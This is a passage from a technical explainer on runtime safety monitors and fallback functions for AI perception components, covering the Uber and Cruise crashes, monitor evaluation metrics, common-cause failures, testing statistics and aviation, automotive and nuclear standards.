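The system lost that time trying to classify her. It labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist in turn, and did not predict her path correctly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* explains that each new label made the system treat her as a new object and discard her earlier movement. This worked like a confirmation timer that restarts whenever the evidence changes. When the system determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained.

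Uber had built in a further delay, called "action suppression", which held back the response for one second to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Smart Cities Dive describes it as a delay in automatic braking, with an audible alert for the operator to take over. The delay used up all but 0.2 s of the remaining time.

A rough calculation shows the effect of waiting one second before braking. Suppose the car was travelling at 39 mph and its brakes took 0.3 s to act and then delivered 7 m/s². If it had started to brake 1.2 s before the impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 20 mph. If it had waited another second, the brakes would not have acted before the impact. Even without the delay, Uber's design ruled out this reduction in speed. The NTSB found that when braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to make it less severe, and relied on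 the operator to take control.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, looked up about 1 second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. This shows that about a second can pass between looking up and acting, although one case can't establish how quickly people respond on average. Even an attentive operator would have had at most 1.2 seconds to respond after the system recognised the emergency.

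The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the NTSB's investigation lists the car's factory-fitted Volvo forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, neither of which was active. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber disabled them because Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's sensors. In draft testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy by disabling these functions without fully replacing them.

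Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and although it could check their behaviour afterwards, it rarely did. After the crash it restored the second operator and began to monitor attentiveness in real time. Such monitoring treats the operator like any other fallback function, which the system has to confirm is available before relying on it.

Each of these decisions had a reason on its own. Suppression reduced needless braking, and the operator was there to handle emergencies. Together they left no function that would brake during the last 1.2 seconds. A hazard analysis of the response itself would have covered the case where a real hazard appears while suppression is active and the operator is looking away.

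### Returning to the primary function

After a successful intervention, the system has to decide whether the primary function may resume control. Returning too early can be as dangerous as responding too late. Using the same threshold to take control away and to give it back can cause the chattering described earlier, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is stable alone.

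Separate thresholds for taking control from the network and returning it, like those on the pendulum, prevent the fastest switching but cannot stop it from recurring if the fault remains. Suppose the fallback function on the runway can steer as well as brake, and that it takes over at 7.39 m and gives control back only at 5 m. If the network still has the fault that caused the alarm, it can steer the aircraft from 5 m back to 7.39 m in 2.7 s, and the fallback then has to take over again.

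A minimum waiting time gives temporary causes, such as a patch of shadow, a chance to pass, but it does not establish that the primary function has recovered. The aircraft's position near the centreline is not evidence of recovery either, because the fallback function steered it there. A better test is to keep the network running without control of the aircraft and compare its estimates with GPS, for example for ten seconds, before letting it steer again.

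The system also needs a limit on automatic recovery attempts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends one because repeated attempts add wear, delay and work for the people in charge. For instance, the aircraft could stop after two interventions on one runway and leave the decision to the pilot. The NASA drone's autopilot could resume the flight plan only if the navigation and velocity data were healthy, the waypoints were valid and the pilot gave permission through the throttle setting.

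The change of control should also be smooth. If the fallback function is holding the nosewheel straight and the network commands 10° of steering, an instant switch to the network will jerk the aircraft sideways. Designers can start the network from the present steering angle or blend the two commands over about a second. Blending is better suited to returning control to the network than to responding to an alarm, because during an alarm it would leave the suspect network with part of the control.

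### San Francisco, 2023

The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then wrongly classified the event as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman beneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

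Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of Exponent's report, the car kept moving instead of making an emergency stop because of three errors: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. A separate report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, confirms the sequence of events. It examines what Cruise told the authorities and leaves the safety of the vehicles to engineering specialists. Cruise or its parent company commissioned both reports, so neither is an official investigation like the NTSB's.

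Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. Here it was the wrong action. The car pulled over based on an incorrect assessment of the collision, when staying stopped would have been safer. Faster detection or a shorter delay would not have helped if the system had still moved the car.

Engineers can apply the HAZOP questions described earlier to each fallback action as well as to normal driving, asking what happens if the action comes too late, in the wrong place, or when it should not happen at all. For the pull-over manoeuvre, the last question leads to the case of a person under the car. A suitable safety constraint would keep the car where it is after contact with anything that might be a person, until a sensor or a human has established that nobody is underneath or in the way. This will sometimes leave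 a car blocking a lane unnecessarily, and engineers have to weigh that risk against the risk of dragging someone.

A similar choice arises when a taxiing aircraft has stopped on a runway after an alarm. If it stays there, a landing aircraft may hit it. If it taxis clear using the camera and network that caused the alarm, it may run off the edge or into a vehicle. Its designers could let it move only when an independent position source is working and the pilot has confirmed that the way is clear. Otherwise, it would stay in place and warn air traffic control.

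## Measuring how much protection a monitor adds

Suppose an aircraft uses a camera-based AI component to taxi along a runway 100,000 times, and the component makes a dangerous error in 100 of these runs. A monitor detects 95% of the errors in time and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other runs. It classifies 98,996 runs correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would provide no protection, but it would classify 99,900 runs correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%.

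Ferreira and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead in this way when one outcome is much more common than the other. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one. It does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how often errors occur, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. For the same reason, it does not measure how many hazards remain or how often the aircraft stops unnecessarily.

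### Three measures of a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that do. Engineers give each test situation a safety score *S*, which is low if an accident follows, and a mission score *M*, which is low if the system fails to do its job. They then compare the system with and without its monitor, and with an imaginary system whose AI component is perfect:

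$$SG=\overline{S_{\text{monitored}}-S_{\text{unmonitored}}}\qquad RH=\overline{S_{\text{perfect}}-S_{\text{monitored}}}\qquad AC=\overline{M_{\text{unmonitored}}-M_{\text{monitored}}}$$

The bar means an average over all the test situations. In the runway example, the three measures come to:

| Measure | Meaning | Number of runs | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain (SG) | Hazards prevented | 95 | 0.00095 |
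| Residual hazard (RH) | Hazards remaining | 5 | 0.00005 |
| Availability cost (AC) | Useful operation lost to false alarms | 999 | 0.00999 |

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, here 0.001 per run. Dividing the safety gain by that total gives the monitor's coverage.

The scores can also reflect how serious an error is. For a car that reads road signs, mistaking a speed limit of 30 for one of 20 is much less dangerous than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30. The safety gain can be negative if a monitor's interventions cause more harm than they prevent. Other researchers have adopted the three measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, uses them for its driving monitor.

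### Ranking three monitors

In the landing study by Dario and colleagues, the best monitor depended on the measure. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The team tested the position and image checks described earlier and a third monitor, which compared values from the network's last layer with the values that layer had produced in correct detections.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
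|---|---|---|---|
| Position check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image check | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Network-value check | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three together | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The position check has the highest safety gain, but it leads the network-value check by only about 13 images and rejects about 200 more correct results. It is the better choice if one missed error does as much harm as 16 or more needless rejections. Otherwise, the network-value check is better. A designer may well accept the extra rejections for an aircraft about to land, but only the hazard analysis can determine whether they are justified.

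The ranking changed again when the team degraded the images. In the thickest artificial fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images. The image check caught nearly all of these errors, with a safety gain of 0.281, compared with only 0.080 for the network-value check. However, the image check rejected about 95% of the foggy images, including most of those the network got right. With the strongest brightness change, it rejected every image, which reduced the residual hazard to zero but left the aircraft without its vision system. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

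A monitor's measured performance also depends on what counts as a success. In the comparison of six monitors described earlier, Guérin and colleagues found that a method called Outside-the-Box, which also checks values inside the network, had a clear lead in the share of the network's errors it caught. It had no clear lead when they counted unfamiliar images instead.

### Errors caught and accidents prevented

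Counting a network's errors can still misrepresent safety, because safety also depends on what happens after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues showed this in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a learned detector had to trigger the brakes. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The team ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels, and evaluated the same monitor twice.

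| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors and wrongly rejected few images by the first count, but by the second it prevented half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. The loss of driving time was so large because one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a system that could resume driving would lose less. However, the simulated car stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look more effective than it would be with real brakes. The accident figure also comes from a small sample, about four accidents prevented out of eight, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 16% and 84%.

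In a second experiment, a drone had lost its navigation and had to find somewhere to land. A learned model proposed landing zones, and a monitor re-examined each one at higher resolution. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by the unsafe zones it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone finally landed. False alarms reduced safety as well as availability, because when the monitor wrongly rejected a good zone, there was sometimes no other safe one, and the drone had to stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was.

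For these reasons, Guerin and colleagues want engineers to state how they score safety and to check that the scoring matches the system's requirements. Ferreira and colleagues add that the testing method matters, citing Haq and colleagues, who found safety violations in whole-system simulations that tests of the network alone had not revealed.

### False alarms when errors are rare

In the runway example the monitor raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are genuine and 999 are false. About 91% of its alarms are therefore false, although its false-alarm rate is only 1%. Safe runs outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1, so the 1% of safe runs that trigger an alarm outnumber the dangerous runs that do.

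A better AI component increases the proportion of alarms that are false. If it made 10 dangerous errors instead of 100 in 100,000 runs, the same monitor would raise between 9 and 10 genuine alarms and 1,000 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be genuine in the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one safe run in 1,050.

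Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per run is hard to achieve for a monitor that checks continuously. A three-minute run with ten checks a second contains 1,800 checks. To interrupt only one safe run in a hundred, the monitor can raise a false alarm on no more than about one check in 180,000.

Whether 999 false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. If each makes the aircraft stop for two minutes, they add 33 hours of delay in 5,000 hours of taxiing, which is a small drawback compared with preventing 95 runway departures. If one needless stop in a thousand leads to a collision with another aircraft, the monitor causes about one collision and still prevents 95 runway departures. The benefit would disappear if nearly one needless stop in ten led to a collision. Designers therefore need to estimate the danger of the fallback action as well as the inconvenience.

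### Adding a second monitor

Suppose engineers add a second monitor that also has 95% coverage. The expected number of hazards that get past both is

$$100\times P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses, given that the first has missed})$$

If the misses are independent, the last term is 5% and 0.25 of the original five hazards remain. If both monitors miss exactly the same cases, the last term is 100% and all five remain, so the second monitor adds no protection. The second monitor's coverage figure alone is not enough to determine which of these is true.

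If the monitors' false alarms are independent, stopping the aircraft when either monitor raises an alarm would interrupt about 1,990 safe runs. Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm would reduce that to about ten, but about ten dangerous errors would get through instead of five.

In the landing study, the three monitors missed errors almost independently. The measured residual hazard was 0.105, compared with about 0.100 if the misses had been fully independent. This is encouraging evidence that checks on different quantities complement each other. However, each monitor missed more than three quarters of the errors. The result is also an average over the test images, so it does not establish that the monitors would stay independent in fog or with a failing camera.

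An average can hide such conditions. Suppose that 96 of the 100 dangerous errors on the runway occur in clear air and four in fog. Each monitor misses one of the 96 and all four of those in fog, so each has 95% coverage. Even if their misses in clear air are independent of each other, both monitors miss about four of the same errors, 16 times as many as we would expect from multiplying their overall miss rates.

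### What monitors share

Fog is a common-cause failure because it defeats both monitors at once. The most obvious source of such failures is a shared sensor. If the AI component and both monitors use one camera, dirt on its lens can mislead all three. A monitor can also depend too closely on the network, as the network-value check did in the landing study. With the strongest artificial noise, the network's errors rose from 20% of images to 82%, and the share of those errors that the check caught fell from about 20% to 6%. The check caught a smaller share because the noise had disturbed the values it relied on.

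Shared training data can also cause a network and its monitor to fail together. If the recorded aircraft positions in the training set are all 1 m too far to the left, a network and a learned monitor trained on them will both learn that bias, and their outputs will agree. Using a different network design for the monitor would not correct the data, so engineers would have to survey some positions again with separate equipment.

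Shared assumptions are harder to notice because they may not appear in any component. A stopping-distance monitor and a rule that limits taxiing speed might use different sensors and software written by different teams, yet both might assume a dry runway. On ice, both would then be too lenient.

Finally, two functions on one computer can fail together if its power supply fails or its memory is corrupted. Bansal and colleagues note that running copies of a function protects poorly against design errors, because every copy contains the same error. They prefer functional redundancy, which uses different methods or kinds of sensor for the same purpose. Different sensors make shared failures rarer because they don't fail in all the same conditions, but some conditions, such as thick fog, affect both lidar and cameras.

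### When a better AI component weakens its monitor

Even when a monitor has its own sensor, its coverage depends on which errors the AI component makes, and retraining changes those errors.

Suppose retraining removes 80 of the 100 dangerous errors on the runway, all 80 of which the monitor already caught. Of the remaining 20, the monitor catches 15 and misses five. Its coverage has fallen from 95% to 75%, although the monitor has not changed. The system still has five hazards, so it is no safer. If retraining also introduced three new dangerous errors that the monitor misses, the AI component would make 77% fewer dangerous errors, but the system would have eight hazards instead of five.

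In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this can happen in practice. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The monitor was conventional software that used a lidar sensor, which the network did not use, and braked if the car was about to hit something. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with different random events and four levels of traffic.

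The team first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. If the car crashed, they replayed the same run with the monitor on and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before the recorded crash. This showed whether the monitor would have prevented that crash. The results for the lightest traffic were as follows.

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
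|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Version 5 was by far the best driver on its own, but with the monitor it crashed slightly more often than version 2. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of its remaining crashes. The effect was strongest with twice as many vehicles on the road, where version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did.

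The result undermines safety arguments that measure the monitor's coverage once and reuse that figure for each new version of the network. These arguments estimate the crash rate by multiplying how often the new version creates a hazard by the share of hazards the monitor misses. Averaged over all four traffic levels, this method would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5, which is 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

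These drivers crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that the numbers apply to real cars. They present the study as proof that the effect exists, but one series of five versions cannot show how common it is. The set-up also favoured the monitor, which could prevent crashes but never cause one by braking needlessly. This makes the loss of safety more striking, since it happened even though the monitor helped every version.

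The finding also limits the freedom, described earlier, to change the primary function without recertifying the aircraft. That freedom depends on a proof that the monitor and its fallback keep the aircraft safe. If engineers know the monitor's coverage only from tests, they need to test the retrained network and the monitor together. Terrosi and colleagues recommend doing this after every change and acknowledge that it is much more work. Developers can at least focus retraining on the errors the monitor misses, because removing those always makes the system safer.

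### May a monitor use the AI component's outputs?

Engineers usually limit common-cause failures in runtime assurance by keeping the outputs of learned components out of the monitor. According to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards prohibit a safety function from using information that engineers cannot verify. This leaves the monitor with very little information. Perception Simplex, their lidar check on a car's obstacle detector, cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake hard for a car parked in the next lane.

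Their Synergistic Simplex design relaxes the rule in two ways. First, when the monitor rejects a command, it can send the learned driving system the reason, such as the position of a missed obstacle. The driving system then proposes a new command, and if the monitor rejects that too, the fallback function brakes. This link carries little risk, because no command from the driving system reaches the car without passing the monitor's check.

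The second link is the controversial one, because it feeds learned information into the monitor. The monitor uses the lane boundaries that the AI layer detected to decide how to respond to an obstacle that the learned detector missed. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues decide which outputs the monitor may use by drawing a diagram of which functions depend on which. Whether the monitor may use a function's output depends on how that function relates to the obstacle detector, whose failures the monitor protects against in this case.

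| Relation to the obstacle detector | Example | May the monitor use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither depends on the other | Lane detection | Yes | An error in the obstacle detector cannot reach the monitor through it |
| Upstream: the detector depends on it | Preparation of the images | No | One error could mislead both the detector and the monitor |
| Downstream: it depends on the detector | Route planning | No | It would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

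They prove that if the obstacle detector fails but lane detection works, the car remains as safe as under Perception Simplex. The proof assumes that the monitor never accepts an unsafe command, that the car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and that every safe action leads to another such state. It also assumes that information flows in one direction, without loops. The application to cars also assumes that every sensor works and, as in Perception Simplex, that obstacles are stationary.

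The guarantee does not cover a failure of lane detection. Bansal and colleagues defend this by comparing lane detection with the brakes. A car that cannot find its lane may drift into oncoming traffic whatever its monitor does, so safe driving already depends on lane detection. They also grant that the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex if both functions fail together. In that case, the probabilities of a hazard are

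$$P_{\text{Perception}}=f_1\qquad P_{\text{Synergistic}}=f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3\qquad P_{\text{no monitor}}=f_1+f_2-f_1f_2$$

Here *f*₁ is the probability that the lane error leads to a hazard by itself, *f*₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. If these are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability of a hazard is 20% under Perception Simplex, 56% under Synergistic Simplex and 92% without a monitor. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that is true only if *f*₃ is small or the two functions rarely fail together.

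The proof gives no estimate of how often the two functions fail together. "Independent" in the diagram means only that neither function uses the other's output. Lane detection and obstacle detection can still share a camera, and in the team's tests the same neural network performed both. Low sun could hide a lane marking and a parked car in the same image, causing both functions to fail at once.

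The team tested what the relaxation gains by making the learned system miss an obstacle and running each design ten times in each situation. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unmonitored car crashed every time, while both monitored designs stopped safely every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no direct danger, the car finished its route once in ten runs with Perception Simplex and seven times with Synergistic Simplex. In a separate simulation of the first link, where the driving system could plan a new route around the obstacle, 29 of 39 runs were successful.

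This is a large improvement in availability. The evidence about safety is weaker, because ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. The runs also took place in clear daylight without other traffic, and the team assumed correct lane detection instead of testing what happens when it fails. Synergistic Simplex is therefore a reasonable design where engineers can show that the two functions rarely fail together. If the functions share a camera and a network, engineers need to measure how often they fail together before anything else.

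### How much testing rare failures need

The figure of 26% comes from a general calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, it completes *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* once this probability has dropped to 5%, which for small *p* requires

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

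The table applies this to the runway example, with runs of three minutes on a single aircraft that never pauses.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Runs without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 100,000 (no monitor) | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 5 in 100,000 (one monitor) | 60,000 | 125 days |
| 0.25 in 100,000 (two independent monitors) | 1.2 million | 7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 17,000 years |

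A system that only just meets its target, with a true failure rate of exactly 5 in 100,000 runs, has only a 5% chance of passing such a test by completing 60,000 runs without a failure. A system with a rate ten times lower has a 74% chance. One failure during the test does not rule out the claim, but it raises the number of runs required to about 95,000. Terrosi and colleagues note that some self-driving vehicles have safety targets so strict that road testing alone cannot show they are met.

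Testing the monitor on its own requires relatively few dangerous errors, but collecting them can take many runs. To demonstrate 95% coverage with 95% confidence, a monitor has to catch 59 dangerous errors in a row. Demonstrating 99% coverage with the same confidence takes 299. If dangerous errors occur once in a thousand runs, collecting 59 of them takes about 59,000 runs. Engineers can create errors faster by simulating fog, blocking the camera or altering the network's output, but the measured coverage then applies to the mixture of errors they created. If a quarter of the real errors happen at runway crossings and none of the simulated ones do, the measured coverage may be far too high.

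With two monitors, engineers also need evidence that the monitors' misses are independent. In a test with 100 dangerous errors, the first monitor might miss five. Only these five show how the second monitor performs when the first has failed. If the second monitor catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Up to 2.3 hazards could then remain per 100,000 runs, instead of the 0.25 expected if the misses were independent.

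Simulators and fleets can run many tests at once, but a simulator may not accurately reproduce the runway. Retraining the network restarts the count of runs, because the earlier runs tested a different network with different errors. The 60,000 runs take more than four months on a single aircraft, so a developer who retrained the network every three months would never finish testing a version before replacing it.

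## What standards and regulators require, before and after entry into service

Tests of practical length cannot show that a failure is as rare as aviation requires, so standards also govern how engineers develop each function, with more rigour required as the possible harm grows. The developer of a system with an AI component must decide which parts to develop with that rigour and justify the choice in a safety argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

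### Dividing the burden

If steering an aircraft off the runway could be catastrophic, steering needs the highest integrity level. Current methods cannot show that a neural network meets that level. The alternative is to assign that level to the monitor and the fallback function, and a lower one to the network.

ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, has rules for splitting a safety requirement between two parts of a system. It grades requirements from ASIL A (the lowest) to ASIL D, and uses QM for those that need only ordinary quality management. A developer can split an ASIL D requirement into D and QM, C and A, or B and B. The two parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. When one part performs a function and the other protects against errors in it, the protection should receive the higher grade.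 An AI component could therefore be QM if its monitor and fallback function are ASIL D.

A monitor alone usually cannot ensure that a requirement is met. If the requirement is that the car stays in its lane, a monitor that detects a departure and sounds a buzzer leaves the car drifting. The car also needs a fallback function that can steer or stop it.

Aircraft developers follow a guideline called ARP4754. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions at once, the guideline lets the developer assign level A to one and at least level C to the other, or level B to both. On the runway, the monitor and its fallback could be level A and the network level C.

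European rules may be stricter than this. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, EASA says it will initially accept only AI components that contain no level A or B items, which rules out the option of two level B functions. It also allows no reduction of assurance level for items within an AI component, so a developer cannot combine two level D networks and claim level C for the pair. If that rule also prevents a monitor outside the network from lowering the network's level, no network could take part in a function whose failure is catastrophic. Developers would need EASA to clarify this before they choose an architecture.

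An integrity level indicates how much confidence engineers can have that a monitor does what its specification requires. It does not measure coverage, the share of dangerous errors that the monitor catches. A level A monitor that checks the brightness of images will almost always do so correctly but will still miss every error that occurs in good light. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in one run in 1,000, and the target is one hazard in ten million runs. The monitor and fallback can then fail on at most one dangerous error in 10,000. A monitor with 95% coverage misses 500 in 10,000, however carefully engineers wrote its software.

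Developers also need evidence of independence. In their recommendations for NASA, Brat and Pai ask developers to identify every dependency between the monitor and the function it observes, and to protect both the monitor and the fallback from whatever makes that function fail. They also want the operating conditions assumed for the monitor and the fallback to match the actual ones. EASA asks developers who rely on redundancy to check that the errors of the redundant items are uncorrelated.

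Even with full independence, the split fails if the fallback cannot perform the task. A monitor can turn a wrong output into a missing one. On a runway this usually helps, because an aircraft without a position estimate can stop. An unpiloted aircraft that has lost its engine and is choosing a landing site by camera cannot stop. Its monitor may correctly reject the network's choice, but the aircraft will still come down. Only the network can find a site in this case, so the network itself must again be shown to be safe enough.

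The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) accept in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that there may be uses in which conventional technology cannot intervene to prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and others in which those consequences are so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify.

### How much a monitor can excuse

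The main aviation documents differ on how much evidence about the AI component a developer can omit once a monitor is in place. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition of F3269, is the most permissive. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, so a developer could use a car component with a long service history, or a product whose source code is unavailable, without the evidence normally required in aviation. The safety assessment sets the assurance level for the monitor, the fallback and the other protective parts.

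Brat and Pai are stricter. They hold that developers who use a monitor must still do all the usual assurance of the primary function, and must assure the monitor to at least the same level. They argue that safety depends on the whole system, and that a well-made primary function is an additional defence against unforeseen interactions. ASTM itself warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor primary function. Brat and Pai reply that developers find out whether the function is poor by doing the usual assurance work.

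EASA takes a middle position. Its Concept Paper has a step called safety risk mitigation, in which a developer can monitor the AI component's output and switch to a traditional backup system. This step can compensate for gaps in explaining the network's behaviour or in learning assurance (EASA's process for controlling the data, the training and the resulting model), but not for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. For example, a developer who cannot fully explain why the network's estimates get worse at runway crossings might rely on a position monitor, but would still have to analyse what happens when the aircraft leaves the runway.

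ASTM's approach is cheaper and makes sense when engineers have proved that the fallback can recover the aircraft whatever the network does. The stricter approach is easier to justify when they know the monitor's coverage only from tests, because that coverage depends on which errors the network makes.

### Binding rules and guidance in aviation

Most of these documents are not law. The binding duties come from general aviation regulation, which applies whether or not an aircraft contains AI. In Europe, the design rules known as Part 21 require the company responsible for an approved design to collect and investigate data from service, report potentially unsafe conditions and correct them. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is also binding. According to EASA (2026), the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and authorities must apply it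 coherently with aviation's safety rules and certification processes.

EASA's proposal for doing this is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) lists acceptable means of compliance and guidance material alongside them. An acceptable means of compliance is a method the regulator has agreed to accept, though an applicant can propose another. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. The proposal is not binding until it leads to adopted rules.

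In the meantime, developers have the Concept Paper. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It can still affect a certification project, because EASA can refer to it in the documents that set the project's terms. Its monitoring objectives cover the following abilities; the runway examples are illustrative.

| Objective | What the system must be able to do | Example on the runway |
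|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how much confidence the AI component's output deserves | A standard deviation with each position estimate |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are inside the ODD, in both range and distribution | Limits on speed and light, and a check for unfamiliar images |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits | A check for jumps larger than the aircraft could make |
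| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within its specified limits | An alarm when the standard deviation exceeds 0.5 m |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data | Each alarm stored with its time and size |

EASA expects inputs outside the ODD to be detected. When one occurs, either the AI component must continue to behave as intended or the surrounding system must keep the operation safe. EASA acknowledges that detecting such inputs is fairly simple for a few sensor values and much harder for images.

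EASA's objectives do not set a detection rate. One applicant might meet EXP-05 with a monitor that detects 70% of foggy images, and another with a monitor that detects 99%. Only the safety assessment can determine whether either rate is good enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting the objectives.

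An industry standard is meant to help fill this gap. A joint group of the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been developing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. The group was still working on it when EASA published Issue 02, and EASA expected to use the result to complete its own means of compliance.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. Without a pilot on board as the last fallback, an automatic function would have to complete the flight or end it safely.

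The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual projects rather than general standards. It agrees on the necessary evidence with each applicant and intends to derive broader standards from that experience. A developer can get a specific answer this way, but has less guidance before the first meeting.

### Road vehicles

Three ISO documents each cover part of the subject for cars. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes one of a network's values and makes it miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as intended, such as when low sun causes an intact network to miss a pedestrian.

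Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, developers derive an AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, then choose measures in the data, the model and the architecture to meet them. The architectural measures include monitors, limits on outputs, and redundant or diverse components. The document also covers measures during operation, after the car is sold.

A monitor in a car has to satisfy both of the older standards. For Perception Simplex, the lidar check described earlier, building the software and hardware to ASIL D would address the risk of a malfunction but not the risk from dense fog, which defeats the check even when the lidar works perfectly. For fog, the developer needs the analysis in ISO 21448 and may have to restrict the ODD or add another sensor.

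These ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO uses to publish material quickly, before full agreement on an international standard.

### Nuclear power

The paper by the three nuclear regulators has less formal standing than any of these standards. It expressly sets neither requirements nor guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of a use of AI does not bind the other two. It is still useful for understanding how the regulators think about the problem.

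They start from the fact that nobody can yet quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, so trust may have to come from the architecture. They suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI component's inputs and outputs. Suppose an AI component sets the speed of a cooling pump, and any speed between 90% and 100% is safe. A simple limiter that enforces this range removes the hazard of a wrong setting, whatever its cause.

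The regulators want operators to monitor both the AI system and the physical plant. They also distinguish uses of AI by how severe a failure would be and how much time there is to check the output. An engineer can spend weeks checking an AI-generated design for a safety system. If AI controls a plant directly, there may be no time to check its output, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failure.

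An AI component can also weaken safety without directly affecting a safety system. The regulators give the example of AI that recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine plant. The turbine might then shut down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown would require the reactor's protection system to act. If that system fails on one demand in 1,000, an increase from one demand a year to four would make a failure likely about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000, even with the protection system unchanged. The same reasoning applies to an AI component that makes its monitor intervene more often.

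### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and a hydrogen-leak forecaster

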